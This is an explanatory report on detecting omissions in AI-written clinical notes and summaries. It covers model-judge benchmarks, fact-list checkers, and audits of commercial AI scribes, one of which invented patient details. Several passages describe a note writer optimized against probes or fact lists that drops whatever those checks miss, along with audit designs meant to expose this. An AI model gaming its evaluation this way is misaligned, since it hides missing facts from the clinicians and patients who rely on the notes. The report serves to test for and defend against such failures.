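Fox and colleagues used the fact lists to make notes with known gaps. They corrected the reference notes, then made 500 pairs, each with an intact note and a copy with one change. The copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had an added false statement or an altered statement in the other 202. Removing a fact completely was hard because clinical notes are repetitive, and about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the checks.

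The researchers then had a language model judge the notes, reading a transcript and one note at a time. They tried eight designs, which varied in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model rated the intact note higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50.

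| Change to the note | Range over the eight designs |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 0.79–0.94 |
| Omitted content | 0.50–0.63 |

Even the best design gave both notes the same score in 41% of the omission pairs. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model and found the same gap, with about 0.95 for added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions.

In practice, the judge has one note and no intact copy to compare it with. In that setting, the best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact notes, a difference that could be chance. In one case, explicitly telling the judge to report omissions helped a little. It flagged 25.6% of the notes with omissions, up from 13.1%, but also flagged 12.1% of the intact notes. Taking several votes and automatically searching for better prompts didn't produce a usable judge either.

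Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an omission leaves no text to check. The judge can compare a false statement in the note with the transcript, but the question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look for.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had found the same weakness outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*, on a task that should be much easier. They gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. A simple program can find them by comparing the two texts. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 on F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. No model scored above 40 on the code changes.

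Fu and colleagues also gave three models the reverse task, finding lines that had been inserted. On poems, all three scored about 99.5 at this task, but 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding missing lines. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone looking for one lost fact in an otherwise good note.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a missing line has no position in the copy. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" at each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The improvement fits their explanation, but the marker also shows where the gaps are, which would help any reader. Testers also can't place such markers unless they already know what a note has lost.

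These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently. But the newer evidence is consistent with these scores. Besides their own results, Fox and colleagues report that a 2026 study by DeLucia and colleagues found that model judges performed at or slightly above chance when assessing the completeness of medical answers.

### Checking one fact at a time

A fact list turns the open question into many specific ones, such as "Does the note include the penicillin allergy?" Checking for a specified fact is the kind of task that models do well. Fox and colleagues measured the benefit on 131 omission pairs they had set aside.

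| What the judge had to do | Preferred the intact note |
|---|---|
| Give the note one overall score | 0.570 |
| The same, with a fact list in the prompt | 0.634 |
| The same, with the fact list and more room to reason | 0.699 |
| Decide separately whether each fact is present | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. Even with the list, a judge that gives one overall score still has to compress dozens of findings into it. The two middle rows come from single runs, so their exact values are uncertain.

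The tester can also lose the benefit of separate verdicts by averaging them, because one missing fact in a list of 38 lowers a note's coverage by only 2.6 percentage points. Intact notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so almost any threshold between them would misclassify many notes. The average reconstruction loss in the hospital letter hid a missing phone number in the same way.

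Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. On the notes they had set aside, this rule detected 20.6% of those with omissions, while the average, based on the same verdicts, detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

They built two detectors around the idea. The first uses separate model calls to list the facts, grade them and check them against the note, then applies the rule about critical facts. The second uses a single call, in which the model follows a prompt from an automatic prompt optimizer to list the transcript's facts, check each one and score the note out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag, and the results in the table use the majority of three runs.

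| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions found | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with critical omissions found | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms on intact notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both detectors miss more than 60% of the notes with omissions, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. How useful the flags are depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have omissions. The pipeline would correctly flag about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 24 others. The single call would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 56, and reviewers using it would have to search for each omission themselves.

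The thresholds also failed on ordinary notes. Fox and colleagues ran both detectors on 261 commercially generated notes from their companion census. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the census had found no fault, and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be right, since the census could have missed omissions, but a hospital using the original thresholds would have many notes to recheck. The researchers then reset the single call's threshold but not the pipeline's. With the new threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2% of the others.

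The pipeline works much as the researchers did when they made the benchmark, which may give it an advantage, and the company behind the study sells evaluation tools. But a simpler method that checked facts one by one, with different prompts, picked the intact note about as often, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one design. The list of facts still needs care. The simpler method used about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged any note that missed any of them, which led it to flag 98.7% of the intact notes.

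A list of source facts also can't show what a note has invented. The pipeline's coverage score was higher for the intact note in only 0.66 of the pairs with added or altered content, a worse result than any of the eight ordinary designs. A tester who uses a fact list should also check the note's statements against the source.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither detector detects when a fact has disappeared from its proper place but remains elsewhere in the note. Suppose a note's allergy section no longer lists penicillin, but its treatment plan still mentions that the doctor avoided amoxicillin because of a penicillin allergy. Either detector would find the allergy in the plan and mark it as present.

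The benchmark tested 57 pairs of this kind. The pipeline flagged none of the damaged notes, and the single call flagged four (7%), about as often as it flags intact notes. Across the whole collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases.

The checker is right by the definition of retention, because a reader can still find the fact. But a pharmacist who opens only the allergy section won't find it, and because only one copy is left, the next person or program to shorten the note is more likely to remove the fact entirely. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. Separate checks would suit notes with fixed headings better than an agent's free-form summary, where a fact may have no proper place.

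### Using a fact list on probe-optimized notes

None of these studies shows that its notes were optimized for questions. Lin and colleagues simply prompted a model to write the summaries, and Fox and colleagues removed facts from corrected clinicians' notes. How the commercial products were trained is unknown. The results help with finding omissions, but they aren't evidence that optimizing a note for questions causes them.

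A tester can apply the same method to a probe-optimized note as follows.

1. List the facts in the source without looking at the note or the probes.
2. Grade each fact's importance.
3. Mark a fact as probed if a reader needs it to answer one of the probes, and otherwise as unprobed. A probe about a drug's name doesn't cover its dose.
4. Check whether each fact is in the note.
5. Report retention separately for probed and unprobed facts, and name the critical ones that are missing.
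6. Do the same for an unoptimized note of equal length.

In the 100-fact example, suppose that ten of the 80 unprobed facts are critical. The results might look like this:

| | Probed facts kept (of 20) | Critical unprobed facts kept (of 10) | Other unprobed facts kept (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized note | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Probe-optimized note | 20 | 1 | 9 |

A single retention figure would again be 30% for both notes. The separate figures show that the optimized note kept every probed fact but lost nine of the ten critical unprobed ones, and the tester can name all nine. The list also gives p, the share of facts that the probes cover, which a tester with only held-out questions has to guess.

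The checker's mistakes can make the difference look smaller than it is. Suppose it recognizes 95% of the facts that a note contains and wrongly reports 5% of the missing ones as present. The optimized note's true retention of unprobed facts is 12.5%, but the checker would report

0.125 × 0.95 + 0.875 × 0.05 ≈ 16%,

and it would report 95% for the probed facts instead of 100%. To estimate the first error rate, the tester can run the checker on the source itself, where every fact is present. For the second, the tester can delete some facts from the source and run it again. The earlier correction for guessing then recovers the true figure: (0.1625 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 12.5%.

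Like held-out questions and planted items, a fact list becomes another set of probes once someone uses it to improve the note. The writer can then drop whatever the list lacks. For example, Fox and colleagues told their model to leave most of what doctors say to educate patients out of its fact lists. A writer trained on those lists would have little reason to keep a doctor's explanation of how to use an inhaler, and checking the notes against similar lists wouldn't reveal the loss.

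Lin and colleagues propose a loop of this kind, in which the summarizer revises its summary using OmitEHR's candidates. This could well produce better summaries, but if OmitEHR then flagged no omissions, that would show only that the summary covered the sentences OmitEHR ranks highly. To check for other omissions, a tester would need a second fact list from a different person or model.

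## Human audits of finished notes

A person who reads the whole source can notice a missing fact that nobody thought to put in a question or on a list. Most audits of this kind concern AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Hospitals rely on a clinician to check and sign each draft, so the number of omissions clinicians catch also matters.

### A census of three AI scribes

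In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used 57 recorded UK consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US clinic visits and 40 scenarios of their own. One product wrote two styles of note, so there were 565 notes in total. Models did most of the auditing, and clinicians checked samples of the results.

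1. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven passes it looked for one known kind of failure, such as an omission or a wrong dose, and in the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate failures.
2. The same model rated each candidate's importance, and 5,898 with a high or medium rating went forward.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every candidate. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so. Both kept 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663.
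4. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the remaining 812 and kept 195, which made 618 verified failures.
5. Claude Opus 5 graded their severity with a written rubric and called 476 of the 617 it graded critical.
6. Two clinicians judged samples without knowing the models' verdicts. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12.

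The clinicians' samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine failures. Altogether they accepted 45 of 46 items. This test can't distinguish whether nearly all the items were real failures or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. It also doesn't measure failures that the model never proposed, because no clinician searched the notes independently.

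Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified failure, and the failures were of several kinds.

| Type of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | 207 | 33.5% |
| Added content | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% |
| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% |

Omissions affected 15.4% of the notes. Other failures included invented patient names and physical examinations said to have taken place over the telephone. The share of notes is more reliable than the number of failures, because an error found in two passes counts twice. By one grouping, the 618 failures represent about 265 distinct errors. The products also had no access to patient records, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

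Training on narrow questions may explain one group of omissions. In 22 consultations, one product left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. For example, one note kept the advice for gastroenteritis but didn't name the condition. The product did this in both of its note styles, and the other two products produced none of the group's 53 failures. A writer trained on probes that never ask for a diagnosis could behave this way, but so could a program whose template has no place for one. Fox and colleagues attribute the loss to the product's note format. Their study contains no evidence that anyone trained or selected these products with probes.

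### Why audits disagree about omissions

Earlier audits found a much larger share of omissions. Biro and colleagues (2025) had medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to two scribes and flag errors in the notes. Anderson and colleagues (2025) graded notes from five products against rubrics for simulated cases. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) had two experts compare notes by ChatGPT-4 with a list of key elements for each case. Fox and colleagues set these results beside their own:

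| Audit | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, one product | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, other product | 54% |
| *One note in three* | 23.1% |

To test how much the reviewer's instructions matter, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of their notes again, with 1,295 candidate failures. This time they asked it whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected, even if it was minor. The model accepted 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%, and 96.5% of the notes had at least one failure, up from 27.8%. Neither review establishes the true rate, because there is no independent answer to compare the results with.

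The strict instructions made omissions especially difficult to verify. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether a fact should have been in the note takes judgement. The models upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content and only 6.1% of the 1,284 from the search for omissions. At the higher rate, the omission search would have produced about 316 verified omissions instead of 78.

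Even so, strictness can't explain most of the gap between the census and the earlier audits. Omissions made up only 31.1% of the 1,295 candidates, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would still have reported an omission share far below 54%. The rest of the gap must come from what the auditors looked for, how they defined an omission, or the products themselves.

The number of omissions an audit finds depends partly on how it defines them. Anderson and colleagues had a separate class for partially correct content, which might include a drug listed without its dose. Another audit could call the missing dose an omission. The census models didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions, 10 of which were rejected for this reason. An auditor who expects the fact under a particular heading would have counted some of those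 10 as omissions.

The share of errors that are omissions also depends on how many other errors there are. If a scribe leaves out ten facts and makes two false statements, omissions are 83% of its errors. If it made ten false statements instead, omissions would be 50%, even though the note would still be missing ten facts.

Products also differ, as Biro and colleagues found when the same reviewers audited two of them. Menz and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. They checked 2,160 data points against a human record and found 46 errors, 10 of them omissions (22%). A fixed list of expected items therefore doesn't always lead to a high share of omissions among the errors.

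Only one of the earlier results uses the same unit as the census. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and assessed 356 of them for errors. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, close to the census's 15.4%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the physicians judged their own notes by their own standards.

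### How many omissions physicians catch

Researchers can plant errors in a text to measure how many of them reviewers miss. In another 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with deliberate errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as Fox and colleagues report in their paper on model judges. On average, they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one sent at least one flawed reply, according to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*.

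The physicians therefore weren't especially bad at catching omissions, as the model judges were, but they would still have let most of them through. A reply to a patient is shorter than a clinical note and the physicians were doing their ordinary job, so an auditor looking for omissions in notes might do better, but a clinician's signature is still weak evidence that a note is complete.

Reviewers' overall ratings don't reliably show whether notes leave something out. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha and colleagues (2025) found omissions in the output of all six scribes they compared, yet rated every scribe's notes good or excellent.

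### An audit for probe-optimized notes

An audit of probe-optimized notes has to determine whether they omit more of the important content than other notes of the same length. The following design would test that.

1. Someone who won't take part in the audit draws a random sample of sources. For each one, the same model writes an optimized note and an unoptimized note of equal length.
2. The auditor reads the source and writes down what a note for the stated purpose needs to contain, without seeing either note, the probes or the scores.
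3. The auditor then receives the two notes in random order, without labels, and records which of the needed facts each one lacks.
4. A second auditor does the same work independently.
5. After both have finished, the organizer reveals which notes were optimized and marks which missing facts the probes covered.

Auditors, like writers of held-out questions, should read the source before the note, because the note would influence what they look for. A doctor who has just read a tidy account of a knee injury may skim past the patient's remark that she lives alone with four flights of stairs. Seeing the probes would have a similar effect, since the auditor would tend to check the facts the optimizer had already preserved.

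Hiding the labels prevents auditors from searching harder in the notes they expect to be worse. This can fail if optimized notes have a recognizable style, such as a string of names and numbers. To check, the organizer can ask the auditors to guess which note was optimized. If they are right much more than half the time, the comparison wasn't blind.

The organizer should also include some notes with a known fact deleted, to measure how many omissions the auditors catch. Some of the suggested omissions should be facts known to be in the note, so that an auditor who agrees with every suggestion gets those wrong. The 13 rejected candidates in the census couldn't be used for this because they may have been real failures.

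Comparing notes on the same source removes much of the variation between easy and difficult consultations. Suppose an audit of 60 sources finds 14 where only the optimized note has a serious omission and 5 where only the unoptimized note does. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Sixty pairs are enough to reveal a large effect but can leave a moderate one in doubt.

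### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly sampled notes and finds no serious omissions. If a share r of all the notes had one, the chance of drawing 60 without any would be (1 − r)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month would have nearly 500 with a serious omission. To lower this upper limit to 1%, the auditor would need to check about 300 notes and find no serious omissions.

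This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every serious omission. If the auditor catches only 30% of the affected notes, roughly the rate in the planted-error study, the bound rises to about 16%. The calculation also assumes that the notes are independent. Sixty notes from 20 consultations contain less information than 60 from separate consultations, because an awkward consultation can cause the same omission in all three of its notes.

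### Estimating what both auditors missed

Two auditors who work separately can estimate how much they both overlooked. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one auditor finds 30 omissions, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second auditor found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second auditor also found 60% of all the omissions, then 24 is 60% of the total:

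30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different omissions, so both missed an estimated 4. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 36 to about 45.

The method assumes that an omission one auditor finds is no easier for the other to find than any other omission. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If the notes also lack 20 reasons for decisions, and neither auditor thinks to look for reasons, the true total is 60 but the calculation still gives 40. For probe-optimized notes, the danger is greatest when the auditors and the probe writers share the same idea of what matters.

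Auditors with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot, but their estimate can be too high instead. If one looks mainly at drugs and the other at the patient's home life, their lists will overlap less, which raises the estimate. Careless matching has the same effect. If the two auditors describe three of the 18 shared omissions so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48.

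Software engineers have used capture-recapture in inspections, where several people separately read a design or a program and list its defects. They estimate how many defects remain to help decide whether to inspect again. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick, Loader and colleagues, 1992) applied the method to design documents. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) found that the estimates can be far too low when there are few inspectors, and recommended a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Two auditors are therefore the bare minimum for notes, and an estimate from only two is better evidence that omissions remain than that none do.

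### Cost, fatigue and disagreement

The census cost about $530 in model calls, less than a dollar per note. Human auditing is far more expensive. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports a mean of 4.5 minutes just to edit a draft note. An auditor who must also read the transcript and list its important facts might need 20 minutes for each source and its two notes. Sixty sources would then take 20 hours per auditor, and longer records would take longer to audit.

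Models can reduce this work by proposing candidates for people to judge, as in the census, but then people see only what the models flagged. If time is limited, it is better for the auditors to read a small random sample in full while models screen the rest. The sample then gives some idea of what the screening misses.

Auditors miss more as they tire during long sessions. Random order spreads this effect evenly between optimized and unoptimized notes, and the notes with known deletions show whether detection is falling. Auditors may also check less carefully after a run of good notes. Fox and colleagues mention a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator where delegates described the risk that clinicians will check less as a product proves reliable.

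Auditors also disagree about which omissions matter. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grades under the severity rubric were more consistent. The physician author graded 20 upheld failures from the census, matching the model's grade in 16 cases and grading one step higher in the other four.

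Auditors can judge an omission by checking whether clinicians would have left out the same fact. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes on those cases, and 21 of their 36 notes (58%) lacked the same item. The paper concludes that the omitted items were probably unimportant. That may be right, but busy physicians can share a habit of leaving out important facts, and the other 15 notes included the item.

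Such disagreements can affect a comparison of optimized and unoptimized notes even when the same auditor judges both. Under the census's strict instructions, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for one product as for another. Under the lenient instructions, the ratio fell to 1.2, and two of the products swapped ranks. Auditors should therefore record every missing fact before grading any of them, so that the organizer can compare the notes once for critical omissions and again for all omissions. If the optimized notes do worse only when all omissions are counted, the people who will use the notes have to decide whether the additional missing facts matter.
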